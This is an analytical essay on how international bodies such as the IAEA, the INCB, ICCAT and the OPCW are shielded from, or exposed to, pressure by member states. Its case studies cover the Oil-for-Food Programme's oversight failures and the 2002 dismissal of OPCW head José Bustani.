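# Independence safeguards for international bodies that allocate or audit controlled resources

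## What these bodies do and why states sit on their councils

Independence safeguards are rules that protect an international organisation's decisions and findings from pressure by the governments that founded it, pay for it and vote in it. They matter most where the organisation allocates or audits something that governments compete for or could misuse, such as fish stocks, opioids, enriched uranium or time on large computers. The rules cover how the organisation picks its leaders, where its money comes from, who votes on what, and who can withhold a report or change it before publication.

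An allocation body decides who receives how much of a limited resource. An audit body checks whether the holders of a resource follow the rules, and reports what it finds. Some examples:

- The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets a total catch for bluefin tuna and divides it among its members. ICCAT (2025) put the totals for 2026 to 2028 at 48,403 tonnes a year in the eastern Atlantic and 3,081.6 tonnes in the western.
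- The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) reviews each government's estimate of the morphine and other narcotics that its patients and researchers need.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to confirm that nobody has diverted material to weapons.
- EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the European Union and participating countries, awards researchers time on publicly funded supercomputers.

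One organisation can both allocate and audit. Under the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*, the International Narcotics Control Board confirms the estimates that cap each country's legal imports and examines statistical returns to see whether governments have complied. The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency planned a similar combination. They expected members to deposit nuclear material with the Agency, which would pass it on to approved projects, considering "equitable distribution" and the needs of poorer regions. That supply role stayed small, and inspection became the Agency's best-known work. Proposals for AI agencies also include both functions, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes one body to spread access and another that might monitor compliance, and the literature review *International AI Institutions*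 likewise treats enforcement and the distribution of access as separate models.

### From treaty to inspector

*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that a principal makes to an agent and can take back. In an international body, authority passes from the treaty to a council of member states, then to the head of the organisation, and then to the secretariat, the permanent staff who do the daily work. States can intervene at every step. The Statute of the IAEA, which opened for signature in October 1956, sets out the whole sequence.

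The founding treaty sets a body's mandate, and governments have the most influence over it while they are drafting. The IAEA's founders gave it a narrow mandate. The Agency applies safeguards, meaning inspections and material accounting, to projects that it supports itself. It applies them elsewhere only at the request of a state or the parties to an arrangement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 later obliged most states to request safeguards. The Agency's founding treaty also requires it to observe the sovereign rights of states. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the General Conference, where every member has one vote, and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. No government can narrow the mandate alone, but one that objects to an amendment can leave by written notice.

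The IAEA's council is its Board of Governors, which sets policy and recommends the budget to the General Conference. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of the IAEA's eight regions has no member among those ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference elects another twenty-two. In effect, the countries with the largest nuclear industries keep their seats. Most Board decisions require a simple majority, but the budget requires two-thirds of those voting, so just over a third of the votes can block it.

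The Board also appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the Conference's approval. Article VII of the Statute places this official "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board". The same article forbids the Director General and the staff to take instructions from any source outside the Agency, and members promise not to try to influence them. These clauses are compatible only because the Board counts as part of the Agency. A government may therefore seek a Board majority for what it wants, but may not instruct the Director General directly. ICCAT's Executive Secretary has less protection, since the *Basic Texts* (2019) provide that the holder serves "at the pleasure of the Commission", with no fixed term.

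IAEA staff carry out the inspections. They have a right of access at all times to the places, data and people they need to account for safeguarded material. But the Agency must consult the state before it designates inspectors, and the state can send officials to accompany them as long as this causes no delay. Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board, which is made up of governments, then decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If it has, the Board calls for a remedy and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

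At the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), national delegates rather than staff negotiate the quotas, with one vote for each party. A recommendation takes effect after six months for every party that has not opted out through the objection procedure. The secretariat prepares scientific reports "for approval by the Commission", and under the Convention the Commission must rely as far as feasible on information from its members' official agencies. A government can therefore influence a quota through the data it supplies before the vote.

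### The case for state representation

Much of the case for giving states seats is practical. An international body has authority over a state only because that state consented, and governments consent more readily to rules they will help to apply. Hawkins and colleagues argue more generally that states become less likely to delegate as their preferences diverge, or when the voting rules don't reflect the real distribution of power. Giving the main holders of a resource no say might make a body more independent, but it might also prevent the body from being created.

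The same governments provide the money. The IAEA charges its administrative and inspection costs to members on a fixed scale, and a member whose arrears reach two years' contributions loses its vote unless the Conference accepts that it could not pay. Enforcement also depends on governments. The IAEA's Board can cut off assistance, ask for the return of material and recommend suspending a persistent violator's membership privileges, but it has to turn to the Security Council for anything harsher. Inspectors need a state's cooperation to cross its border and enter its facilities.

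Another argument for state seats is the principle that unelected officials should answer to someone. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, observe that there is no global public that could vote such officials in or out. Nor does being affected by a body's decisions clearly entitle someone to a vote. An oil cartel's decisions affect anyone who buys petrol, yet few would conclude that every motorist deserves a vote in it. The officials can instead answer to states, which gave them their authority and can withdraw it.

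The arguments from consent and payment are strong, but they justify less power than states usually get. Consent justifies a say in the mandate, and payment justifies a say in the size of the budget and access to the accounts. Neither requires letting a government vote on its own quota or on an inspector's finding about its own reactor.

The INCB shows that states can accept a body on which they do not sit. Its thirteen members serve as individual experts, not as representatives of governments. The UN's Economic and Social Council, a body of states, elects three from a list drawn up by the World Health Organization and ten from government nominations. The Council can dismiss a member for losing the required impartiality only if nine members of the Board recommend it. When the Board and a government disagree about an estimate, the Board may set and publish its own figure. This gives the Board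 real power, but within limits. Members serve five-year terms and may seek re-election from the same governments whose figures they examine, and the Board may not question statistics on drugs that a government needs for "special purposes".

### Independence and accountability

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's page *International Narcotics Control Board (INCB)* describes the Board as "independent and quasi-judicial". This description, like the ban on outside instructions in the IAEA Statute, concerns formal independence, which is the protection from state instruction that a treaty or statute gives. An organisation's formal independence can differ greatly from its actual independence, which is the freedom from state pressure that its staff and experts have in practice.

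Principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study employers and employees, helps to explain the gap. Its concern is agency slack, which Hawkins and colleagues define as independent action that the principal does not want. The agent may shirk, doing as little as possible, or may shift policy towards its own preferences. Principals respond by screening candidates, monitoring work and punishing deviation. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, the leeway a principal deliberately grants by setting a goal and leaving the method open, from autonomy, the room for manoeuvre that remains once all the controls are in place. Their example is the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could largely choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but had little autonomy because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. An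 agency with detailed rules and light controls may therefore have more autonomy than one with a broad mandate and a council that monitors it closely.

The theory also helps to distinguish proper direction from improper pressure. For Hawkins and colleagues, a principal must be able both to grant authority and to revoke it. One government acting alone can usually do neither, so it is better seen as a third party, which may lobby the principal or try to influence the agent directly. A Board resolution is therefore an instruction from the principal, but an ambassador's private word to an inspector comes from a third party, even if the ambassador sits on the Board.

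Principal-agent theory is less useful for judging whether the principal ought to get its way, because it takes the principal's wishes as given and counts any departure from them as failure. That standard is awkward for an auditor whose principals are also the parties it audits. Grant and Keohane offer a better one by defining accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability operates after the fact, although the prospect of a sanction can deter violations beforehand. The right to hold actors accountable belongs to the people a decision affects under the participation model, and to those who entrusted the power under the delegation model.

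States can delegate to an agent or to a trustee. An agent carries out the will of whoever appointed it. A trustee has official duties and discretion in performing them, and can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the office's powers and served the office's purpose. Judges are the standard example, since a judge who rules against the government that appointed them has not failed in the job. An audit body fits the trustee model far better, as does an allocation body that works from published criteria. A trustee can be both independent and accountable. An inspector, for example, takes no instructions about what to find but must afterwards show that the work was competent and honest.

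In practice the delegation and trustee models get mixed up. Grant and Keohane note that senior World Bank officials who severely antagonised the US government, among them the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign, and they regard this as the delegation model working properly. Under the trustee model, the case for resignation would depend on whether the official had neglected a duty. Observers also judge international organisations by several standards at once, including the interests of member states, the purposes in the founding charter and changing ideas of harm and benefit, so an inspection report can satisfy the charter and still anger half the council.

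Grant and Keohane argue that these organisations are subject to control, since states supervise them through executive boards and can withhold funds. They rate the constraints on multilateral organisations as strong, stronger than those on most firms, campaign groups or powerful states. Their concern is that these organisations are accountable mainly to powerful states.

### The checked state as checker

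That direction creates the central difficulty for any body that allocates or audits a controlled resource, because the state being checked is also one of the checkers. The IAEA Statute gives each Board member one vote, and the voting article makes no exception for a member whose own compliance is in question. At ICCAT the overlap is open and routine. NOAA's *U.S. secures major win for bluefin tuna fishery* (2025), an announcement by the US ocean fisheries agency, reports that American negotiators won an extra 231 tonnes for their own fleet at the 2025 meeting. That raised the US quota by 17 percent, while the total for the western Atlantic rose by 13 percent.

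The following year the United States told ICCAT that it would count only its commercial catch against the western bluefin quota, though it would still report recreational catches. The European Union rejected that reading of the rule in a letter to the Executive Secretary, *EU Comments* (2026). Both are members with fishing fleets, and the United States had helped to write the limit it was interpreting in its own favour.

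The letter is also evidence for state councils. Rivals have reason to watch each other closely, and a government may notice or dare to raise problems that a secretariat would let pass. But this works only while their interests conflict. Grant and Keohane argue that when national regulators in informal networks have similar interests, they are more likely to collude against outsiders than to restrain each other. The same applies to a council whose members would all like a larger catch. Mutual monitoring also works badly against the strongest states. Apart from the World Trade Organization, Grant and Keohane find few cases in which powerful states have let an international body supervise their conduct. The Oil-for-Food scandal, over the UN's supervision of Iraqi oil sales, is the best-known example of what can go wrong when council members have their own stakes in a programme they oversee.

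States exert their influence through five main channels:

- people: who nominates, appoints, reappoints and removes the head, the experts and the inspectors
- money and mandate: who pays, on what conditions, and who can narrow the body's task or let it lapse
- allocation decisions: who votes on the shares, and whether a state with a claim takes part
- access and findings: who lets inspectors in, supplies the data, and can delay or soften a report
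- review: who investigates the body itself, and who receives the results

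## How oversight failed in the Oil-for-Food Programme

The Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil between 1996 and 2003 despite United Nations sanctions, as long as the money paid for food, medicine and other approved purposes. The UN had to both allocate and audit, deciding which sales and purchases could go ahead and checking that the proceeds did not go straight to Saddam Hussein's government. It failed at both tasks, and the governments best placed to correct the failures sat on the committee in charge.

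Most of the evidence comes from *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the main report of the Independent Inquiry Committee. Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed the committee, which later criticised him. It was led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and its staff conducted more than 1,100 interviews and collected over twelve million pages of documents. Russia and China refused to give it important information and some US federal bodies would not cooperate, so its findings about the UN are firmer than those about governments.

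### How the programme worked

The Security Council banned most trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait. Iraq turned down two early offers to allow limited oil sales because it wanted the sanctions lifted entirely. In May 1996 it accepted terms that let it choose who bought its oil and, outside the Kurdish north, who supplied its goods. *Briefing by Paul A. Volcker* (2005), a statement to US senators, counts this among the key concessions Iraq won.

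An oil buyer registered through its own government's mission to the UN and signed a contract with Iraq's State Oil Marketing Organization. Independent experts called oil overseers negotiated a pricing formula with the Iraqis, usually every month, and sent it to the 661 Committee for approval. Two overseers could then clear each contract. The buyer paid into an escrow account at a French bank, which released money only for approved purposes. About two-thirds of the money bought goods for Iraqis, and most of the rest compensated victims of the Kuwait war. The UN kept 2.2 percent for its administrative costs.

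Suppliers signed contracts with Iraqi ministries for goods on a distribution plan that the Secretary-General had approved. The Office of the Iraq Programme, the secretariat unit in New York, reviewed each contract's price and paperwork. The contract then went to the 661 Committee and was approved if no member objected within a set time. Inspectors certified the goods at the border before the bank paid the supplier.

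The 661 Committee, named after the resolution that imposed the sanctions, included all fifteen members of the Security Council. Most were represented by junior diplomats with little experience of complex projects. Soon after its creation, the committee adopted a rule that all fifteen members had to consent to every decision, though the reason is unclear from its minutes. The chair had little authority. One former chair recalled that his power consisted of saying yes when the five permanent members agreed. The committee's rules also did not require it to investigate or act on a reported violation unless the violation involved arms trafficking.

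The Security Council made this committee's job much bigger by letting Iraq sell more oil. Iraq could at first sell $2 billion of oil in each 180-day phase. The Council raised the limit to $5.256 billion in 1998 and abolished it in December 1999. By the end of the programme, Iraq had sold more than $64 billion of oil to 248 companies, and the escrow account had paid for almost $37 billion of goods.

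### Surcharges, kickbacks and smuggling

Iraq earned about $10.2 billion illicitly during the programme. Less than a fifth of that came through contracts that the UN had approved. The Independent Inquiry Committee broke it down as follows:

| Source of income, 1997–2003 | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Surcharges on oil sold under the programme | 229 |
| Kickbacks on goods: "after-sales-service" fees | 1,056 |
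| Kickbacks on goods: inland transport fees | 527 |
| Oil sold outside the programme to Jordan | 3,377 |
| Oil sold outside the programme to Syria | 3,132 |
| Oil sold outside the programme to Turkey | 807 |
| Oil sold outside the programme to Egypt | 45 |
| Other border trade in oil | 1,030 |
| Total | 10,203 |

The oil surcharge began in the second half of 2000 at ten cents a barrel, and Iraq soon raised it to fifty. Buyers could afford it only if the official price was below the market price, so Iraq proposed low prices for December. The overseers rejected them, exports stopped for twelve days, and the programme lost more than $2 billion in expected revenue over three months. Iraq then lowered the surcharge to 25 to 30 cents. Many established oil companies had left by then, and little-known middlemen bought in their place. 138 companies paid surcharges, some of them by delivering cash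 to Iraqi embassies. The embassy in Moscow alone took in more than $52 million.

Kickbacks on goods raised seven times as much as surcharges on oil. A supplier would add a charge to the contract price, typically ten percent, and submit the inflated contract to the UN. Once the UN paid from the escrow account, the supplier could pass the extra money to Iraq without losing any profit. Fraud was easier with goods than with oil because a truck or a hospital machine has no published world price. The kickbacks came to about 4 percent of all spending on goods. The inquiry's final report implicated more than 2,200 companies in 66 countries, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank.

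Smuggling differed from both because the proceeds never passed through the escrow account. Iraq sold most of this oil under trade agreements with neighbouring governments, so much of the smuggling was hardly secret. UN inspectors had no mandate to examine the cargoes. The table gives the value of the sales, of which Iraq received only about $3.2 billion in cash. Volcker's Senate statement gives $2.6 billion for manipulation inside the programme, but the inquiry's detailed accounts give $1.8 billion for this and list $2.6 billion as what Iraq earned from Jordan before the programme began.

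### What the governments knew

The 661 Committee heard about the surcharges almost at once, from the press and from its own overseers. The overseers also told the Security Council that nearly all Iraqi oil was going to contract holders who played no part in shipping or financing it. The Committee agreed only to send buyers a warning. Russia, whose companies bought the most oil, blocked a US proposal to restrict sales to established companies, saying that evidence was lacking. British and French drafts to tighten buyer registration failed in the Security Council.

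Britain and the United States eventually curbed the surcharges through another use of the consensus rule, which gave each member a veto over the price formula. In October 2001 they began withholding approval until tankers had loaded, so that the official price could match the market price. This left middlemen with less profit from which to pay surcharges. Russia and China objected but could not prevent it. Fewer companies were willing to buy on these terms, and sales fell from 620 million barrels in 2001 to 462 million in 2002, which reduced the money available for food and medicine. Iraq dropped the surcharge in September 2002.

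The members also knew about the smuggling, and each camp tolerated the part that suited its politics. Sanctions had hurt Iraq's neighbours badly, and the UN Charter allows states in that position to ask the Security Council for help. When Jordan asked to import Iraqi oil, the Committee "took note" of its plans, which neither allowed nor forbade the trade. It put off a similar Turkish request for several years and then removed it from the agenda. The United States accepted the trade with Jordan and Turkey but objected to Syria's, which Russia and France were reluctant to act on.

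Syria reopened a disused pipeline from Iraq in November 2000. When accused in the 661 Committee, it said it was only testing the line for future legal trade, according to the Irish parliament's record (Oireachtas, 2005). The Committee could not agree even to send Syria a letter of inquiry. In 2001 Britain and the United States proposed bringing all of Iraq's border trade under control, but China, France and Russia opposed the plan. Syria joined the Security Council in 2002, which gave it a seat on the Committee and the power to block any inquiry into itself.

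The response to smuggling by sea shows that members could act when they agreed. A multinational naval force patrolled the Persian Gulf, successive chairs of the Committee pursued the matter diplomatically, and Iran cooperated. Smuggling by sea fell, apart from one large episode in early 2003.

Iraqi officials told the inquiry that they favoured companies from countries they thought sympathetic to ending sanctions, above all Russia, France and China. This also gave three permanent members of the Security Council a growing commercial stake in a trade they were supposed to supervise. It does not show that Iraq bought votes with contracts, because it was rewarding governments that already leaned towards its position.

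Rivalry between governments left the programme short of oil overseers. The rules called for at least four, but three of the first four resigned by June 1999. The Independent Inquiry Committee traced the delay in replacing them to a dispute between China and the United States. China said an earlier understanding entitled it to fill the first vacancy, while the United States wanted its own candidate and distrusted a team of Russian, French and Chinese overseers. For more than a year, the one remaining overseer, a Russian, negotiated the price of all the oil alone.

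A recusal rule barred overseers from clearing contracts with companies from their own countries. While only a Russian and a French overseer remained, the rule kept them from clearing contracts worth more than a third of total sales. Those contracts went to the 661 Committee, where the Russian and French governments both had a say. The rule therefore moved these decisions from experts with a possible conflict of interest to governments with a larger one.

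### Who used contract holds

Any member of the Committee could stop a contract for goods by placing a hold on it. The United States and Britain put holds on hundreds of contracts for items that might have military as well as civilian uses, according to the Middle East Media Research Institute's summary of the inquiry's findings (MEMRI, 2005).

Prices received far less scrutiny. In 2001 and 2002, when Iraq was demanding kickbacks on every contract, the secretariat sent the Committee at least seventy reports that questioned prices. Members appear to have placed a price-related hold on only one. Britain identified fifteen suspicious contracts in April 2001, and all but one went through.

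Officials later told the inquiry that they had no specific proof and no complaints from companies. They also said that their governments cared more about feeding Iraqis and stopping weapons, and that they relied on the secretariat to check prices. These explanations have some merit, because the secretariat was withholding detailed evidence. But the Committee had public reports of kickbacks from 1997 and never ordered an investigation, so it was partly responsible for the lack of proof. Britain and the United States proposed remedies, but they too left overpriced contracts alone while freely using holds against possible weapons imports.

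Holds also did harm. Experts commissioned by the inquiry found that holds, Iraqi obstruction and other delays contributed to sporadic deliveries of medical supplies. Holds also hindered repairs to infrastructure. The Security Council gradually moved approval of less sensitive goods to the secretariat, which sped up deliveries but left price checks to an office that was failing to do them.

### Two masters for one office

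Volcker presented the report to the Security Council in September 2005 and said that "no one seemed clearly in command", according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. The Council usually left the secretariat to run programmes, but in Oil-for-Food it kept much of the daily control for its own committee of diplomats, while the secretariat administered the rest.

Benon Sevan, who headed the Office of the Iraq Programme, answered in effect to both Secretary-General Kofi Annan and the Security Council's sanctions committee. Annan told the inquiry that the Committee managed the programme and that Sevan worked for it. Yet Annan had appointed Sevan and had the authority to remove him, which the Committee did not. Louise Fréchette, the Deputy Secretary-General, formally supervised Sevan and spoke to him nearly every day. She said the supervision never worked that way in practice, and that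 she had assumed all was well because no member state complained. In principal-agent terms, Sevan had two principals, and each could assume the other was watching him.

The secretariat could not check prices properly. Its workload grew from hundreds of contracts to 4,000, and the items on them from about 8,500 to nearly 185,000, without a matching increase in customs experts, who were not specialists in international commodity markets. Even so, by late 2000 it had collected good evidence of kickbacks, including company names, bank accounts and amounts. Sevan did not pass this on to the Committee, which had repeatedly asked for information. Annan and Fréchette knew of the kickbacks by early 2001, but none of the regular reports to the Security Council mentioned them.

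The inquiry also concluded that Sevan had secretly solicited and profited from oil "allocations", which Iraq gave to selected people and which let them name a buyer and collect a commission. His corruption helps to explain why his office stayed silent, but not why fifteen governments did so little with what they already knew.

### Auditors without money or authority

The General Assembly set up the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) in 1994 to audit the UN secretariat and investigate misconduct. The Oil-for-Food Programme was outside the regular UN budget, so its managers controlled the money for investigating it. When OIOS investigators asked for more funds and staff, Sevan refused. His office was also slow to obtain visas for them. The investigators had relatively few cases about the programme, most of them from 2002 and 2003.

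The internal auditors of the nine UN agencies working in northern Iraq did little better. They completed sixty-six audits, less than one per agency per year. The Food and Agriculture Organization did half of them and the International Telecommunication Union did none. The auditors made over 1,150 recommendations, many of which managers ignored without consequence. The agencies also resisted requests from Sevan's office and from OIOS to see their audit reports, so nobody could get an overview of the whole programme.

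The programme's funding further weakened oversight. Governments that contribute voluntarily to an agency normally want to know how it spends their money. The money for this programme came from Iraqi oil sales, so donor governments had less reason to ask, and the agencies did not have to account to Iraq.

Better funding alone would probably not have been enough. The UN's external auditors, the Board of Auditors, were the heads of three national audit offices, and no manager could limit their staff or budget. They spent about $1 million on the programme, less than a thousandth of its administrative costs. They concentrated on whether the financial statements were accurate and identified no fraud. Even an auditor with secure funding must choose to examine the main risks, which here were prices and Iraq's dealings with its contractors.

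### The case for the programme

The programme did feed people. The inquiry's experts estimated that average food supplies in Iraq had fallen below 2,000 kilocalories per person a day by 1994–1995. After deliveries started in 1997, supplies rose to between 2,500 and 3,000. In central and southern Iraq, the share of young children with stunted growth fell from more than 30 percent in 1996 to about 22 percent in 1999, and the experts estimated that the country had about 360,000 fewer malnourished children in 2000 as a result. The experts found no data reliable enough to estimate how many deaths the programme prevented, though Algeria's delegate told the Security Council that it had saved millions of lives.

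Alongside their praise, they noted that the diet was short of vitamins and minerals and that control over rations strengthened the regime's hold on the population. They thought spending on local production and jobs would have done more good than years of handouts.

The inquiry also credited the programme with helping to keep Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction. By relieving the worst hunger, the programme made sanctions easier to sustain when several governments wanted to drop them. No such weapons turned up after the 2003 invasion, but it is hard to say how much the programme contributed, since sanctions and weapons inspections had begun years earlier. The illicit $10.2 billion also undermined this goal, because Iraq could spend much of it outside UN control.

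Defenders of the programme can fairly argue that Iraq would not have accepted a stricter scheme in 1996, so the alternative may have been no programme at all. That is a better reason for letting Iraq choose its trading partners at the start than for ignoring years of warnings. Iraqis bore the losses, and their delegate asked the Security Council for compensation.

### The reforms and what survived

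The inquiry recommended an Independent Oversight Board with an independent chair and a majority of independent members. The board would have been responsible for audits and investigations, including their staffing and budgets, throughout the secretariat and in many agencies. The inquiry also wanted the General Assembly to appoint a chief operating officer, on the Security Council's recommendation, to protect administrators from political pressure.

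Member states chose a weaker oversight body, the Independent Audit Advisory Committee, which advises the General Assembly but does not direct auditors. In its first report, in 2008, the committee recommended that every OIOS division draw up its annual work plan before the budget and base its request for resources on that plan. This partly addressed the weakness that Sevan had exploited, because divisions would have to justify their funding by the work that needed doing. Other controls came slowly. OIOS (2007) complained that the UN had no formal internal control framework, and it was still asking for one the following year.

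The Procurement Task Force, the most aggressive of the reforms, started work in January 2006 and investigated fraud in UN purchasing. According to The Daily Star (2007), it had eighteen staff, seven of whom had come from the Volcker inquiry. Its head, the former US prosecutor Robert Appleton, reported through the chief of OIOS.

An expiring mandate favours a body's opponents, because they need only prevent a renewal. The Task Force began with a six-month mandate, and each extension required a new decision. Late in 2007 Appleton warned that five investigators were about to leave because of the uncertainty, and that companies would wait until the team had gone. The General Assembly extended the mandate for 2008, but so late that investigators left and ongoing cases suffered.

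By October 2008 the Task Force had taken on 437 cases and completed 222. It had identified more than twenty significant fraud and corruption schemes in contracts worth over $630 million, although it could establish clear losses of only $25 million. Member states disagreed about its future (United Nations, 2008). The United States wanted to preserve its work within OIOS. Singapore, an early supporter, now said the team had too little accountability and that UN tribunals had faulted its treatment of staff. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, objected that certain states had pressed for the Task Force's creation outside the normal budget process. Russia said OIOS already had investigators and did not need to absorb any from elsewhere.

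These governments had interests of their own. According to the Heritage Foundation, Russia and Singapore led the resistance to an extension after investigators had implicated some of their nationals, and Russia proposed an amendment to bar Appleton from OIOS. The complaints about procedure did have some basis. The Board of Auditors, which audited the Task Force at the General Assembly's request, recorded staff complaints that the investigation rules were unclear. But it found that the team had worked professionally and within UN rules, and it recommended keeping the team's skills. Its findings supported clearer procedures for a permanent unit.

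When the Task Force closed at the end of 2008, its more than 150 unfinished cases went to the OIOS Investigations Division. A United Nations committee asked the Secretary-General to ensure that the division had enough expertise "within its approved structure". Member states never created the stronger oversight board or the chief operating officer. The Audit Advisory Committee still exists, and so does an Ethics Office that Annan set up at the time of the inquiry, but neither conducts investigations.

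## Choosing and removing the people in charge

A treaty can forbid a director-general to take orders from any government, but a government that has helped choose a like-minded director-general has little need to give them. Similarly, Russia's proposal to bar Robert Appleton from the UN's oversight office would have influenced future investigations without interfering in any particular case.

Governments can use their control over appointments at every stage. They nominate candidates, so an expert whom no government supports may never reach the ballot. If a term is renewable, the office-holder knows which governments will decide on the next one. Governments may also be able to dismiss the office-holder early, or they can leave a post empty. China and the United States left posts empty when they argued over the Oil-for-Food Programme's oil overseers, so one man had to negotiate the price of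 all Iraq's oil.

An official may side with a government because they agreed with it from the start or because they want another term. A ban on reappointment addresses only the second motive, since governments can still pick people who already agree with them.

### The opium board and the radio board

The League of Nations' *International Opium Convention* (1925) created the Permanent Central Board, eight experts who monitored the world trade in narcotics using statistics sent by governments. According to a 1950 United Nations study republished by UNODC, the drafters wanted members who understood the interests of producing, manufacturing and consuming countries but did not represent them. Board members could not hold any office that put them in "direct dependence on their Governments". Government representatives sat on a separate committee that dealt with policy.

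The early interpretation of this rule excluded every official in active government service. By 1948 the UN's Economic and Social Council, which had taken over the appointments, had endorsed a looser interpretation that let serving officials join the Board if they took leave for the whole term and accepted no instructions during it. But officials on leave still depend on their governments for their careers after they return.

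Pay was another weakness. In 1925 the drafters expected that first-class people would need high salaries, but by 1950 members had never received more than their expenses. An unpaid member needs another source of income, which makes the rule on dependence harder to keep.

Governments cannot start the removal of a member of the International Narcotics Control Board, because removal requires a recommendation from the Board itself. Under the Single Convention of 1961, the Board took over drug statistics and governments' estimates of the drugs they needed. A 1931 convention had required those estimates. Estimates for domestic consumption had to be based "solely on the medical and scientific requirements" of the country, according to the text published by the U.S. State Department.

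The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has stricter rules for board members in office. Its Radio Regulations Board approves the rules that staff use to register each country's radio frequencies, and considers matters that those rules cannot resolve. Under Article 14 of the ITU's constitution, the Board's part-time members serve "as custodians of an international public trust" and do not represent their countries or regions. They may not take instructions from governments, companies or anyone else. They must also stay out of decisions that directly concern their own country's radio frequency authority.

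A body that hands out something valuable needs to control both who can be a member, as the opium convention did, and which cases a member can decide, as the ITU's rule does. The ITU's rule still has a gap, since a member may take part in a decision about a rival country's frequencies. If governments go on disputing one of the Board's rules, the question goes to a conference of states.

Another article of the ITU's constitution asks governments to refrain "as far as possible" from recalling their own nationals from the posts of secretary-general, deputy secretary-general or bureau director between the Union's main conferences. So a government can still withdraw one of the Union's most senior officials mid-term.

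### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and verifies that states destroy their chemical weapons. Its founding convention forbids the director-general from taking instructions from any government. The convention sets out how members appoint and reappoint the director-general but includes no procedure for removal.

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the OPCW in May 1997. Members reappointed him by acclamation in May 2000, a year early and with US support, for a term ending in May 2005. As late as May 2001, the US representative thanked him for his "tireless work", according to a letter from Bustani in the OPCW's records. The convention allows only one reappointment, so his critics could no longer threaten to vote against his renewal and had to either wait four years for his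 term to end or remove him.

The campaign to remove Bustani began in late January 2002. Brugger (2002) reports in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* that the United States, together with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, first asked Brazil to arrange his departure. In the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, Bustani says that John Bolton, then a US undersecretary of state, visited him and gave him 24 hours to resign. A former deputy of Bolton's told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that Bolton was "very much in charge" of the campaign but that the idea was not his.

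On 21 March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against, and 18 abstained. The motion needed two-thirds of all members, so it failed. The United States then called a special session of the full conference of member states. On 22 April the conference voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss Bustani immediately. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against.

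The two votes went differently partly because of how the organisation counted abstentions. In the Council, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. In the conference, abstentions did not count towards the required two-thirds majority, so the 48 votes in favour were more than enough, although they came from only a third of the OPCW's 145 members.

Money may also have affected the result. The United States paid 22 percent of the budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that the country had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani said €6 million was still unpaid and asked whether the organisation's independence was "this cheap".

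The US representative, Donald Mahley, set out the case for removal in a speech, and Bustani answered the main charges:

| US complaint | Bustani's answer |
|---|---|
| Poor financial management, including a deficit in 2000, had helped to force deep cuts in inspections | Members had underfunded the organisation for three years, and its external auditor had approved the 2001 accounts |
| He disdained the Executive Council and did not consult members | He treated all members equally, whatever they paid |
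| He pushed the OPCW into the Security Council's dealings with Iraq | Members had told him to seek universal membership, and that included Iraq |
| He expanded the organisation's role in responding to chemical terrorism | The OPCW had unique expertise to offer |

GAO, the US congressional audit office, recorded that other member states shared the concerns about the OPCW's management. But GAO could not complete its planned comprehensive review because OPCW officials and the US State Department both limited its access. Bustani said that he had offered to submit to an independent inquiry and that his critics had refused. The conference therefore had no neutral finding on the charges when it dismissed him.

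Bustani also damaged his own case. On 5 April he wrote to every member's foreign minister that no director-general should depend on the whims of a few large contributors. According to Mahley's *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (2002), Bustani privately offered the deputy's post that same day to an American "freely chosen by the United States". Washington refused, and Mahley read the offer aloud to the conference. If Mahley's account is right, the threat of dismissal had led the head of an inspection agency to bargain with a senior appointment.

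The day after Bustani's dismissal, Ambassador Donald A. Mahley described a hierarchy among the OPCW's governing bodies and said the United States had explained its view of the director-general's role to Bustani as early as 1998 (*Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley*, 2002). John Gee, the Australian deputy whom Bustani had earlier tried to remove, ran the organisation after the vote. Gordon (2002), in *New OPCW Head Appointed*, reports that members chose Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina as director-general on 25 July, after three months without one.

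Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that its director-general was not a staff member and that the dismissal was a political decision, which no tribunal could review. *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected both arguments. The judges held that ending an international official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the reasons are political and the organisation's highest body makes it.

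The tribunal found the special session procedurally correct but the stated reason for dismissing Bustani, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague. It held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that members could not have "unfettered discretion" to cut it short. Dismissal might be justified for grave misconduct, but only after the accused had been able to present a defence before an independent and impartial body, an opportunity Bustani did not have.

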